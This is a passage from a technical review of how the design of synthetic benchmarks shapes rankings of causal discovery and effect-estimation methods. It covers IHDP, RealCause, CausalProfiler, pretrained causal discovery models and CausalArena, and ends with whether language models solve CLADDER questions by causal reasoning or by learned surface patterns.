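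In a time series, the weight on a variable's own past has no units, but the weights on other variables do. A cause can also act at several delays. Herman and colleagues therefore treat a variable's own past separately and measure another variable's influence by summing its weights over all delays.

The generator starts from a process in continuous time, observed at regular intervals. For each variable it draws a number q between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the variable's previous value if the interval has length 1. It then draws one interval length Δ, usually close to 1, for the whole dataset, and the weight becomes q^Δ. With q = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the weight is 0.25. The generator divides the remaining variance between other causes and noise, much as in the method for single tables, and solves a system of equations to give every series a variance of 1.

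In the resulting series, R² has a slight tendency to rise along the causal order, the opposite of what UUMC produces in single tables. This surprised Herman and colleagues. One possible reason is that their R² for time series measures how well each value can be predicted from the past and present only. Effects that come later therefore cannot help to predict their common cause, whereas in a single table they can.

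R²-sortability in time series can depend on how R² is calculated. Christopher Lohse and Jonas Wahl, who first extended R²-sortability to time series, left a variable's own past out of the calculation. Herman and colleagues include it, and in one of their examples this turns a rising pattern into a falling one.

Sampling a continuous process at intervals also makes the noise terms of different variables dependent, as in the earlier example of a series observed only every second step. Herman and colleagues show that this dependence is small when the intervals are short, but their generator omits it.

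### Beyond linear models with normal noise

Most of this evidence comes from linear models with normal noise, no hidden common causes and no cycles. In these models, the correlations carry all the information the data contain about the causal graph, so a designer who controls the correlations controls every clue. With other noise or nonlinear equations, the data can contain other clues, and some are legitimate because real data of the same kind would contain them too. For example, the forest theorem does not apply to linear models with uniform noise, because the shape of the noise reveals the directions of the arrows. Ormaniec and colleagues found that LiNGAM, which uses this information, did very well on such data but significantly worse when they standardized the data after generating it.

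The iSCM works with any equations, whereas the published onion and UUMC algorithms are for linear equations. In nonlinear tests with 100 variables, the median F1 score of NOTEARS was 0.50 on raw data, 0.43 after ordinary standardization and 0.61 on iSCM data. NOTEARS therefore does not always score highest on raw data, and a ranking from linear models may not carry over to nonlinear ones.

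## How far do the designer's choices decide which method wins?

Even when a generator's data don't reveal the causal order, somebody chose its equations, and that choice can favour one method over another. Changing a single equation can move a method from near the bottom of a ranking to the top. The clearest example comes from effect estimation, where many benchmarks are semi-synthetic. The people and their characteristics are real, but a program generates the outcomes, so researchers know the true effect of the treatment on each person.

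### The infant health benchmark

The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomized trial that offered specialist child care to premature babies with low birth weight. It found that the care raised their scores on cognitive tests. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned the trial into a benchmark, now known as IHDP. Hill kept the real measurements, 25 for each child, and the real treatments. To imitate a study without randomization, Hill removed the treated children whose mothers were not white, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. Hill then replaced the test scores with simulated ones. For a child with measurements x, the average outcomes without and with the care are

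μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

where A is a fixed offset and β is a list of random weights. About 60% of the weights are zero and the rest lie between 0.1 and 0.4. The program sets ω so that the average effect among the treated children is 4. Each draw of β produces a new dataset, and papers usually report the average error over 100 or 1,000 of them.

Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) found in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* that almost every paper proposing a new method for estimating CATE at the major machine learning conferences had used IHDP. CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect among people with the same characteristics. In an influential 2017 comparison on IHDP, a neural network called TARNet had an average error of 0.88, while the causal forest, a method built from decision trees, had an error of 3.8.

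Curth and colleagues traced the gap to several features of the data. TARNet predicts each child's outcome with and without the care and subtracts one from the other. The causal forest estimates the difference directly, which helps when the difference is simpler than the outcomes. In IHDP the difference is a straight line minus an exponential curve, so it is no simpler. Forests also predict by averaging over similar cases, so they cannot follow the curve at its steep end, where there are few children. TARNet also benefits because both outcomes depend on the same quantity xβ and it uses part of its network for both predictions.

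The way researchers average the errors also affects which method wins. In 100 IHDP datasets, the standard deviation of the effect across children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. The few datasets with a very large spread dominate the average error. They are also the least realistic, because the care greatly harms some children in them. In datasets with a small spread, the forests did better than the neural networks.

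### One changed equation

To test this explanation, Curth and colleagues replaced μ₁ with μ₁ + μ₀ and left the children, their treatments and the untreated outcomes as they were. The effect of the care is then xβ − ω, a straight line. Here is what the change does if ω is −6 and there is no offset:

| xβ | Outcome without care | Effect of care, original | Effect of care, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
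| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 20.1 | −11.1 | 9 |

On the altered data the causal forest did best throughout, and the neural networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests. Each ranking is correct for the equations that generated its data. The original equations were one of several set-ups that Hill used to compare estimates of the average effect among the treated, and nobody chose them for their realism.

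A popular benchmark can also discourage some lines of research. In IHDP, every variable that affects the outcome also changes the effect of the care. A method that tries to separate these variables from ones that affect the outcome without changing the effect of the care tends to score badly, because IHDP has none of the second kind, and its inventors may struggle to publish it.

### A generator fitted to real data

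Researchers can fit the equations to data instead of writing them by hand. RealCause, which Brady Neal and two co-authors introduced in 2020, trains a generative model on an existing dataset. The model learns how treatment depends on people's characteristics, and how the outcome depends on both. It can then generate new data, including each simulated person's outcome with and without treatment, and users can adjust the treatment effects.

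IHDP is a convenient test of this approach because its true effects are known. Poinsot and colleagues fitted RealCause to IHDP again and compared the average effect in the fitted model with the true one, which was 4.02 in the original experiment:

| What they varied | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original experiment) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The random seed, 20 times | 0.38 | 1.77 |
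| The dataset, 100 times | 0.95 | 9.45 |

The seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. Poinsot and colleagues also ran all 20 seeds on each of the 100 datasets. The 20-seed average error was above the published 0.17 on every dataset, below 0.5 on about half, and above 1 on 19. RealCause did worst on datasets with unusual effects. Its average error was more than 2.5 on each of the six datasets where the true average effect was above 8.

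RealCause includes checks of whether the generated treatments and outcomes resemble the real ones. Poinsot and colleagues compared the runs that passed these checks with all the runs, and found a significant difference in error for only one of the 100 datasets. With 20 runs per dataset, they could have missed moderate differences. But theory also gives little reason to expect the checks to work, since models that fit the same observations can imply different effects.

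An error of this kind does not make the answers in a RealCause benchmark wrong, because researchers score methods against the fitted model's own effects, but the benchmark may pose a different problem from the one in the real data. The greater risk is that the benchmark favours methods that resemble the fitted model, as Curth and colleagues expect of benchmarks built this way. Poinsot and colleagues argue that rankings based on RealCause also change from run to run, though the figures they give are for the average effect, not for rankings.

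### When a method's assumptions fail

Researchers usually test a method on data that satisfy its assumptions. Poinsot and colleagues instead tested a causal normalizing flow, a neural network that answers counterfactual questions, on data that violate its assumptions. The flow learns to compute each variable from its parents and its noise in a way it can reverse. To answer a counterfactual question, it recovers a unit's noise from the observed values and reuses that noise to compute the counterfactual values. This requires that different noise values never produce the same result.

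In the first experiment, Poinsot and colleagues took a model with three variables and replaced its noise u with functions that violate this requirement, such as a sine wave. The typical counterfactual error was 0.127 before the change and between 0.060 and 0.132 in the 17 altered versions. The flow cannot identify which noise value occurred, but because the equations add the altered noise, every value that fits the data gives the same counterfactual. Part of the improvement may come from the sine waves having half the variance of the original noise.

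The second experiment used two models with the same observations but different counterfactuals. In both, x₂ = u if x₁ is at least 0, where u is noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If x₁ is negative, then

x₂ = u − 1 in model 1

x₂ = −u in model 2

In both models, x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 0 when x₁ is negative. If a unit has a negative x₁ and x₂ = −0.2, its noise was 0.8 in model 1 and 0.2 in model 2. Setting x₁ to 1 would therefore change x₂ to 0.8 in model 1 and to 0.2 in model 2.

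The flow's error was 0.158 on model 1 and 0.583 on model 2. When the researchers gave a third variable the same kind of equation, the error was 0.147 on model 1 and 1.037 on model 2. The flow learned model 1 every time, probably because such networks usually make each variable an increasing function of its noise, which is true only in model 1. A benchmark with only model 1 would have made the flow look like a good method.

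Montagna and colleagues made the broadest test of this kind for causal discovery, using the hidden causes, measurement errors, cancelling influences and unusual noise described earlier. Methods based on score matching held up surprisingly well, with fewer false or missing arrows than other methods. They estimate how the logarithm of the data's probability density changes with each variable, and use this to find variables that have no effects. The generator starts from a nonlinear model with additive normal noise, which score matching methods also assume. The test therefore shows how well these methods perform when the data depart from the model they assume, and a different starting point might have favoured other methods.

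### Sampling from a declared class of models

*CausalProfiler* replaces the hand-picked model with a class of models that the user defines. The user sets the number of variables, the density of the graph, the share of hidden variables, the form of the equations, the noise, the type of causal question and the number of rows of data. The program draws models at random from this class, generates data from each, picks the variables for the questions, and computes the answers by intervening in the model.

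The paper proves that if the variables have finitely many values, every dataset in the declared class has some chance of appearing. This guarantee holds only if the program gives each possible rule its own region of the noise. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no parent has four possible rules, but one with five such parents has about 4.3 billion, so the guarantee is practical only for small models. It also allows some models to be far rarer than others.

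The researchers examined 9,600 sampled models with three to five variables to see which kinds were rare. Even with 30% of the variables hidden, 83% of the models had no hidden common cause. The correlation between parents and their effects averaged about −0.3, although nothing in the design obviously favours negative values, and the researchers could not explain why. A user who asks for a broad class of models may therefore get mostly one kind.

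The researchers also compared four neural methods. DCM uses diffusion models, NCM and VACA use other kinds of network, and CausalNF is the flow that Poinsot and colleagues tested. Each row of the table covers 500 models, and the entries are mean squared errors in the average effect:

| Class of models | DCM | NCM | VACA | CausalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, 1,000 rows of data | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.421 | 0.463 |
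| Neural network equations, 1,000 rows | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Neural network equations, more variables, 50 rows | 0.078 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

DCM came first on linear equations and last on neural network equations. How a researcher summarizes the errors also matters. DCM's largest error on linear equations was 34, against about 10 for NCM and CausalNF, so someone who cared about the worst case would not choose it. VACA's average leaves out the 53% of linear cases where it failed because of numerical problems.

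### Missing values, failed runs and default settings

Ferdous and Gani used their toolkit to compare eight methods for causal discovery in time series. DYNOTEARS, a method related to NOTEARS, was nearly perfect on linear data. To find out how much of this came from the pattern of variances, they added two controls: the method that sorts variables by variance and then runs regressions, and a version of it that picks the order at random. These are the F1 scores:

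| | Raw data | Standardized data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Order by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Random order scores well because most arrows in these graphs run from past to present, so their direction is already known. Only one to three arrows per graph connect variables at the same moment. Standardization reduced DYNOTEARS's lead over the next best of the eight methods from 0.23 to 0.05. In a separate test on raw data with 1,000 time steps, sorting by variance worked better on larger graphs, scoring 0.70 with 4 or 8 variables and 0.94 with 16 or 32.

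Choices unrelated to the equations also affected the results. Six of the eight methods, including DYNOTEARS, do not accept missing values, so deleting some entries changed the winner to CUTS+. The only other remaining method, a version of VAR-LiNGAM that fills gaps with column averages, scored 0.61 when entries were deleted at random and 0.50 when the highest values were deleted.

That version of VAR-LiNGAM at first looked better than it was, because a programming error made 171 of its runs fail and the averages left them out. The failures occurred where the method had selected only a few past time steps to use, so leaving them out biased the averages. After Ferdous and Gani fixed the error, its score on nonlinear data fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Settings matter as much. With its default settings, CUTS+ found no arrows in one set of tests, but with tuned settings it scored 0.82 and 0.86 on the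 same kind of data.

Ferdous and Gani also ran the methods on a generator from their earlier TimeGraph benchmark. The generator is their own work, but they chose its equations before they built the toolkit. The equations contain sines, cosines, squares and cubes. If x is spread symmetrically around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, so a linear method misses an arrow between them. On a version with seasonal cycles, DYNOTEARS scored 0.21, even though they had tuned it using the true graphs. Random order scored 0.10, and the other methods scored close to that. The test used only two sets of noise for each of nine configurations, but the drop from 0.99 is far too large to be chance.

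Some rankings are less sensitive to the designer's choices. In the toolkit's tests of effect estimation, TARNet came first and X-Learner last on both linear and nonlinear data. However, these tests left out confounding, the main difficulty in observational studies.

### Which safeguards help?

Strong evidence supports repeating an experiment with many seeds and datasets, because RealCause's average error rose more than fivefold when Poinsot and colleagues used 100 datasets instead of one. But repetition cannot reveal a bias that all the datasets share. Curth and colleagues ran each method five times on each of 100 datasets, and the ranking of methods still depended on the outcome equations.

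Trivial baselines take almost no effort to run and have worked well. Ordering the variables at random already gave 0.79, so DYNOTEARS's score of 0.99 was weaker evidence that it could discover causes than it would have seemed without the two controls. But a baseline detects only the shortcut it was written to exploit. For example, sorting by variance does not detect the clue in the number of relatives.

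Curth and colleagues recommend comparing methods that differ in only one respect. TARNet and the causal forest differ both in the type of model and in whether they estimate effects directly, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. The researchers could separate the two influences by adding forests that estimate effects indirectly and a neural network that estimates them directly. Such comparisons help explain why one method outranks another on a benchmark, but the ranking may not hold on other benchmarks.

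Stating what the data can identify helps readers interpret a score. Ferdous and Gani state that their linear data with normal noise can leave some arrows undetermined. DYNOTEARS recovered nearly all of the arrows anyway, probably because the noise has the same variance for every variable in these tests. So far they give such statements only for linear equations and one kind of nonlinear equation. Nobody has measured whether the statements change how researchers read results.

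Organizers can also hide the generator from contestants. In 2016, Vincent Dorie and colleagues ran an effect-estimation competition in which the people who submitted methods had not created the data. This prevented contestants from tuning the data to their own methods, but Curth and colleagues examined some of the competition's simulations and found that they too systematically favoured certain algorithms. The secrecy was also temporary, since researchers have reused the data in later papers. In the climate competition described earlier, organizers hid the true causes, and methods that ranked raw regression coefficients still won.

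Poinsot and colleagues' principles, such as declaring the class of models and testing beyond a method's assumptions, have less direct support. Their experiments show that the problems exist, but no study has compared benchmarks that follow the principles with ones that don't. The best evidence comes from *CausalProfiler*, which several of the same researchers developed. Declaring the class showed that DCM ranked first only on linear equations. In one of the paper's examples, a company that wants to estimate how price affects sales fixes the causal graph and the question, which it knows, and varies the shape of the noise and the amount of data. The company gets a ranking for its own kind of problem, provided that it is right about the graph.

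## What does a score mean when a model was trained on similar generators?

Most causal discovery methods work on one dataset at a time, but a causal discovery foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many simulated datasets, often millions, and the graphs that produced them. Given a new dataset, it outputs a graph in one step. Its score on generated data therefore depends partly on how closely the test generator resembles the training generator.

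### From a table to a graph

Lorch, Sussex and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, introduced an early model of this kind, called AVICI. Training repeats three steps:

1. A simulator draws a causal graph and generates a table of data from it.
2. The network takes the table as input and outputs a probability for every possible arrow.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability it gave to the true graph.

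Suppose that, among the simulated tables that look like a particular table, 70% came from graphs with the arrow A → B. If the network outputs the probability p for this arrow, its average score on those tables is

0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.7. The best output is thus the frequency of the arrow among similar tables in the training data. Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, state the general result for a similar model, CSIvA. With unlimited capacity, it outputs exactly the probabilities of the graphs given the data under its training generator. Another generator would make different probabilities correct for the same table.

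Lorch and colleagues trained AVICI on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs with normal noise of constant size. They then tested it on other graph families, with function settings outside the training range and heavy-tailed noise of varying size. On nonlinear data with 30 variables and some interventions, its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks true arrows above false ones (1 is perfect), fell from 0.97 on data like its training data to 0.65 on shifted data. Its F1 score there was still 0.71, against 0.41 for the best competing method.

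### Two training generators from 2026

Developers have since made their generators much broader. CDFM and FoundCause were both trained only on simulated data:

| | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 2 to 100 | 2 to 50 |
| Rows | 50 to 4,096 | 100 to 599 |
| Graphs | Six families, including small-world and clustered graphs | Random attachment and seven other families, including hubs and imitations of gene networks |
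| Mechanisms | Linear, nonlinear, physics-inspired and discrete | Linear, neural networks, at least 18 other nonlinear families and probability tables |
| Noise | Normal, Laplace, Cauchy, log-normal and others | Normal, Laplace, uniform, Cauchy, mixtures and others |
| Hidden variables | In 15% of training batches | Usually up to 30% as many as the visible ones |
| Record of a hidden common cause | Two-headed arrow | Entry in a separate matrix |

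The last row affects what the models can learn. In the three-equation example, X causes Y and a hidden U affects both. The correct answer for CDFM contains only X → Y, because CDFM gives a direct arrow priority over a two-headed one. FoundCause has to report both the arrow and the confounding, but its generator deletes the confounding entry if the correlation between the two variables is below 0.1. When c = −1 and the influence of U exactly cancels that of X, the training answer would be an arrow without confounding.

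The FoundCause generator also gives each task a difficulty level ζ between 0 and 1. In the part of the generator that produces most tasks, a variable with causes has a linear equation with probability 0.9 − 0.6ζ, which falls from 90% for the easiest tasks to 30% for the hardest. Harder tasks also have less normal noise and more missing values. A quarter of the tasks with more than two variables have a difficulty level below 0.2. The network trains on roughly four million different datasets.

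### Mechanisms absent from training

A broad generator is necessary because these networks can fail completely on unfamiliar equations. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, 2024) trained CSIvA on 15,000 datasets, each with two variables, one of which caused the other. The network only had to find the direction, so random guesses would be wrong half the time. The researchers standardized the data so that the variances could not reveal the direction.

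Most of the networks made almost no errors when the test data came from the same kind of model as the training data. The error rate rose to about 50% when the researchers kept the noise the same but switched to a kind of equation absent from training. Unfamiliar noise had less predictable effects.

Splitting the same 15,000 datasets among several kinds of equations reduced the error on linear and nonlinear test data from about 50% to about 20%. Networks trained on six kinds of noise had error rates below 10% on almost all of them. But no generator can include every possible noise distribution. Several older algorithms need no assumption about the noise but work only for a limited class of equations.

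A broader generator can also make a question unanswerable. Let X and N be independent noise with a Gumbel distribution, and let Y = −X + N. No linear model in the reverse direction produces these data, but a nonlinear one does:

X = log(1 + exp(−Y)) + M

where M is independent of Y. Networks trained only on the linear model or only on the nonlinear one identified its direction. A network trained on equal numbers of both was wrong about half the time, because every table was equally likely to have come from either model. If 90% of the training tables had come from the linear model, the best output would have been a 90% probability for X → Y, and the network would have seemed to know the direction.

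Montagna and colleagues argue that such coincidences are extremely rare among models with additive noise, even when a further function distorts the result, so mixing these models is usually safe. Linear equations with normal noise are an exception, and CSIvA did no better than guessing on them, whatever its training data.

These failures are consistent with AVICI's success on shifted data because the tests were different. Lorch and colleagues changed the settings of the functions within a family, whereas Montagna and colleagues replaced the family. In larger graphs, independences alone can also reveal some causal directions, which is impossible with only two variables.

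### The overlap problem

Li and colleagues state the difficulty formally. Write D_i for the datasets in a benchmark B and A_i for their true graphs. An older method M computes each graph from one dataset:

Â_i = M(D_i)

A foundation model first obtains its parameters θ from a set of training models E:

θ = Pretrain(E), Â_i = M_θ(D_i)

The score is the average of a measure, such as F1, that compares each estimate Â_i with the ground truth A_i. For a foundation model, it depends on the training data E as well as the benchmark B. E and B may share individual causal models, or only a generator or a family of graphs. Once researchers publish B, later developers can add it to their own training data.

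Tests with fresh random seeds do not remove this dependence. CDFM's developers tested it on 15 families of mechanisms with seeds not used in training, but nearly all of those families also appear in their description of the training generator. The table compares the F1 scores that AVICI's and CDFM's developers reported on generated data with those from CausalArena, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. The baseline is GES, or in CausalArena its extension GIES, which works like GES when there are no interventions.

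| | Developers' test | GES in that test | CausalArena, synthetic models | GIES in CausalArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVICI, linear | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| AVICI, nonlinear | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| CDFM, 1,000 rows | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

CausalArena mixes linear and nonlinear equations, so AVICI has the same score there in both rows. The tests differ in difficulty and in how they score edges that a method leaves undirected, so overlap between training and test generators may not explain the whole change. Still, both models beat GES on data their developers chose and lost to GIES on data that others chose.

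### Rankings in CausalArena

CausalArena was designed for this situation. Of its 1,000 synthetic, 100 operational (such as the wildfire model) and 100 formula-based models, Li and colleagues have published half in each group and are keeping the rest for a leaderboard, to release in later versions. They compared 18 methods. Seven are pretrained, ten are older search, regression or optimization methods, and one is a control that runs regressions with the variables in a random order. These are F1 scores for some of them on 1,000 rows without interventions:

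| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Formula-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| AVICI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause leads throughout, but the order below it changes. CauScale, another pretrained model, beats PC on synthetic models but barely beats the random control on formula-based ones. TabCausal comes from the same research group as CausalArena, so its results are less independent than the others'.

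Some results reflect how developers trained their models. CauScale was trained on graphs that included some with hundreds of variables, and it is the only method whose score rises with the size of the graph, from 0.35 with 10 variables to 0.48 with 100. Its F1 score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 as the data grew to 10,000 rows, although more data usually helps a statistical method. Arrow, which is also pretrained, declined with more data too.

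Li and colleagues checked whether overlap explains the ranking by comparing each model's documented training with the categories in the synthetic models. FoundCause's documentation covers 13 of the 16 mechanism families, and AVICI's covers two. They then compared each model with the average of four search methods, separately for documented and undocumented categories. FoundCause led by about 60% on both. AVICI trailed by 25% on undocumented categories, about six percentage points worse than on documented ones. The ranking of the leading models hardly changed, and they conclude that documented coverage does not explain it.

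This is useful evidence against the simplest explanation, but the test is mild. Each synthetic model with 100 variables mixes six to ten families of mechanisms, and its result counts towards the score of every family it contains. A model with an undocumented mechanism therefore usually also has documented ones. In the two-variable experiments by Montagna and colleagues, by contrast, the whole test dataset was unfamiliar.

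Holding back half the models protects the operational models better than the synthetic ones. Developers cannot train on the hidden models themselves, but the paper lists the synthetic generator's graph families, mechanisms and numerical ranges, so a developer could write a similar generator and produce any number of training examples. The operational models are harder to imitate because each describes a particular situation. Li and colleagues encourage developers to disclose whether they trained on the published models or on related generators, and they plan to add new models over time. Their published results cover all 1,200 models, not just the hidden half.

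### Does a broad generator transfer to real data?

The developers argue that a sufficiently varied generator will include something close to most real systems. *CDFM* supports this with a theorem that an ideal model recovers the true graph as the number of rows grows, provided that the true mechanism belongs to the training class and no other graph with any mechanism in that class could produce the same data. But the Gumbel example shows that adding mechanisms can violate the second condition. CDFM's generator also includes linear equations and normal noise, a combination that generally violates it. When the developers retrained a copy of CDFM on two-variable data that included this combination, it guessed the direction correctly in such cases about half the time, as expected when the data don't determine the direction.

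Their stronger evidence comes from real measurements. On data from a laboratory light tunnel with experimentally established causes, CDFM had an F1 score of 0.73, ahead of TabCausal at 0.60 and DirectLiNGAM at 0.50. CDFM found 62% of the true arrows, and 89% of the arrows it reported were correct. *FoundCause* reports an average F1 of 0.53 for its model on 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, compared with 0.52 for GRaSP, the best older method, and 0.47 for CDFM. FoundCause and GRaSP each had the best F1 score on three datasets.

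Li and colleagues got a different order on 13 real tables. CDFM came first with 0.39 and TabCausal second with 0.34, while FoundCause, the leader on all three kinds of generated data, scored 0.21. Both these tables and FoundCause's 14 datasets include the protein measurements by Sachs and co-workers, light-tunnel data and records from an online shop's software. But FoundCause's collection also includes samples from hand-built probability models such as ASIA, whereas Li and colleagues' includes six ordinary observational datasets, on subjects such as cars and concrete. FoundCause's developers also averaged ten runs of their model on each dataset and removed some arrows afterwards, steps they did not apply to its competitors. Scores varied widely from table to table, and for many of the tables the published graph is an expert's judgement. We therefore cannot tell from these averages which model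 is better on real data, but the model that ranked first on generated data did not rank first on these 13 tables.

FoundCause's best result is on the Tübingen pairs, real two-variable datasets whose causal direction is known. It chose the right direction for 78 of 102 pairs, against 69 for CDFM. When pairs from the same source are given less weight, FoundCause scores 68%, CDFM 57%, and SLOPPY, a method designed for two variables, 70%. The CDFM paper reports 67% for its model with this kind of weighting, on 95 pairs.

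FoundCause was trained without any of these datasets, but some of its training data was modelled on them. The generator applies "Tübingen-like" transformations to 35% of its two-variable tasks and skews some other tables to resemble the Sachs measurements. This may help the model with real data in general, or mainly with these benchmarks. Either way, the benchmarks are not fully independent of the training generator.

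Much of the transfer also seems to come from conventional statistics. FoundCause receives 45 precalculated statistics for each pair of variables, including correlations and measures of asymmetry between cause and effect. Retraining the network on the same generator without these statistics lowered its average F1 on the 14 datasets from 0.53 to 0.17. Even with a broad generator, this network did not learn usable substitutes from the raw tables.

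FoundCause's ability to detect hidden common causes transferred poorly to data from outside its own generator. Its developers compared it with FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden causes and needs no training. On new data from FoundCause's generator, FoundCause's F1 for identifying confounded pairs was 0.30, against 0.20 for FCI. When the developers hid variables with several effects in five hand-built networks, FoundCause's F1 fell to 0.15, while FCI's stayed at 0.20. When they hid randomly chosen variables in the 14 benchmark datasets, both scored below 0.1.

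## Do language models pass generated causal questions by causal reasoning?

The developers of a causal discovery foundation model know which generator they trained it on, but outsiders do not know what text a commercial language model was trained on. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a good score on causal questions comes from reasoning or from having seen similar questions in training. Much of the dispute concerns CLADDER, which Zhijing Jin and co-workers released in 2023 to generate causal questions in words.

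### From a causal model to a yes-or-no question

CLADDER produces a question in four steps:

1. The program picks a causal graph and one of ten kinds of question, which together cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.
2. It picks a story that gives the variables names.
3. It sets the probabilities in the model and calculates the answer from them.
4. It writes the question from a fixed template, asking about either an increase or a decrease.

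Suppose that in the graph, watering a plant affects both its roots and its flowering, and the roots also affect flowering. The program might set these probabilities:

| | Not watered | Watered |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deep roots | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of flowering with shallow roots | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of flowering with deep roots | 90% | 80% |

An unwatered plant flowers with a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42%, and a watered one with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. A question in CLADDER's format would then look like this:

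"Consider a world with only these influences. Watering has a direct effect on root depth and on flowering. Root depth has a direct effect on flowering. The probability of flowering is 42% for unwatered plants and 68% for watered plants. Will watering increase the chance of flowering?"

Nothing in this world affects both watering and flowering, so the effect is the difference, 26 percentage points, and the answer is yes. If the template's question had been about a decrease, the answer would be no.

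Early language models did little better than guessing, which is right half the time. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to a series of OpenAI models. Some of the newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, a setting known as reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
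| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

Many researchers have taken such scores as evidence that language models can reason about causes. Jin and co-workers replaced the nouns in their questions with nonsense words and saw almost no change in performance. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and co-workers searched many benchmarks for surface features that predict the answers, and ranked CLADDER among the least vulnerable. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) calls CLADDER perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark of its time, but warns that a model might already have learned in training which variables cause which.

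### What a random forest learns from the wording

Clarke and colleagues suspected that the generator leaves patterns in its questions. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, including their length, their first, second and last probabilities, and whether they contained words such as "increase" or "overall". The forest had no information about the causal graph, but it answered 87% of new questions correctly.

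Clarke and colleagues also trained four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on published CLADDER questions. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the newly generated questions. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large one, which they take as a sign that the models were learning superficial patterns. That is plausible, but the examples could also have taught the models the correct formulas. Either way, training on CLADDER questions was enough for a high score.

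The scores for individual kinds of question are more revealing than the averages:

| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Effect through an intermediate variable | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
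| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten kinds | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

For questions about the average effect, Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease gives the right answer almost every time, even though some questions contain as many as seven probabilities. They call this a shortcut, but it is also the correct method for the watering question. Without a common cause, the chance of flowering after somebody waters a plant equals the chance among plants that were watered anyway. By the earlier rule on informative items, such questions cannot separate causal from associative reasoning, so a high score on them is evidence for neither.

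Collider questions concern two causes of a common effect, like the empty battery and the broken starter. When the question is whether one cause affects the other, the generator's answer is always no, whatever the numbers. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should therefore get nearly all of these questions right, as the forest does. GPT-5.2 scored 59% with reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol 70%. The forest also did better on questions about people who received the treatment, scoring 99% while all three reasoning models scored between 88% and 89%.

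The deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine every outcome, show the opposite. The forest did no better than guessing on them, so its features cannot explain GPT-5.5's score of 94% with reasoning. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. The model had the same training with and without reasoning, so exposure to CLADDER alone does not account for the gain. These comparisons don't prove that the models reason causally, since they may use subtler patterns than the forest. But they are evidence against the models mainly applying the patterns that Clarke and colleagues identified.

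Nobody has observed CLADDER questions in the training data of these models. Clarke and colleagues infer exposure from the many public copies of the data, the more than 380 citations of the 2023 paper, and the rise in scores with each model's release date. Scores would also rise if newer models were simply better at reasoning. Another group found somewhat more direct evidence when OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLADDER's style without being asked for it. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the published questions (94.1% to 95.2% on four sets) as on the new ones (94.7%), so it had probably not memorized individual answers, though it could still have learned how the generator works.

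### Deleting what a causal reasoner needs

Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the graph, the background conditions, or both from the questions. This lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They conclude that the models were not using information that formal causal reasoning requires.

The test is weaker than it looks because a reader can often guess the missing information. Without the sentences about roots, the watering question still gives the figures 42% and 68% and asks for a yes or no answer. The sensible answer is yes, since nothing in the text suggests a common cause. In longer questions, the choice of probabilities can also hint at the graph, and familiar variable names hint at the direction of its arrows.

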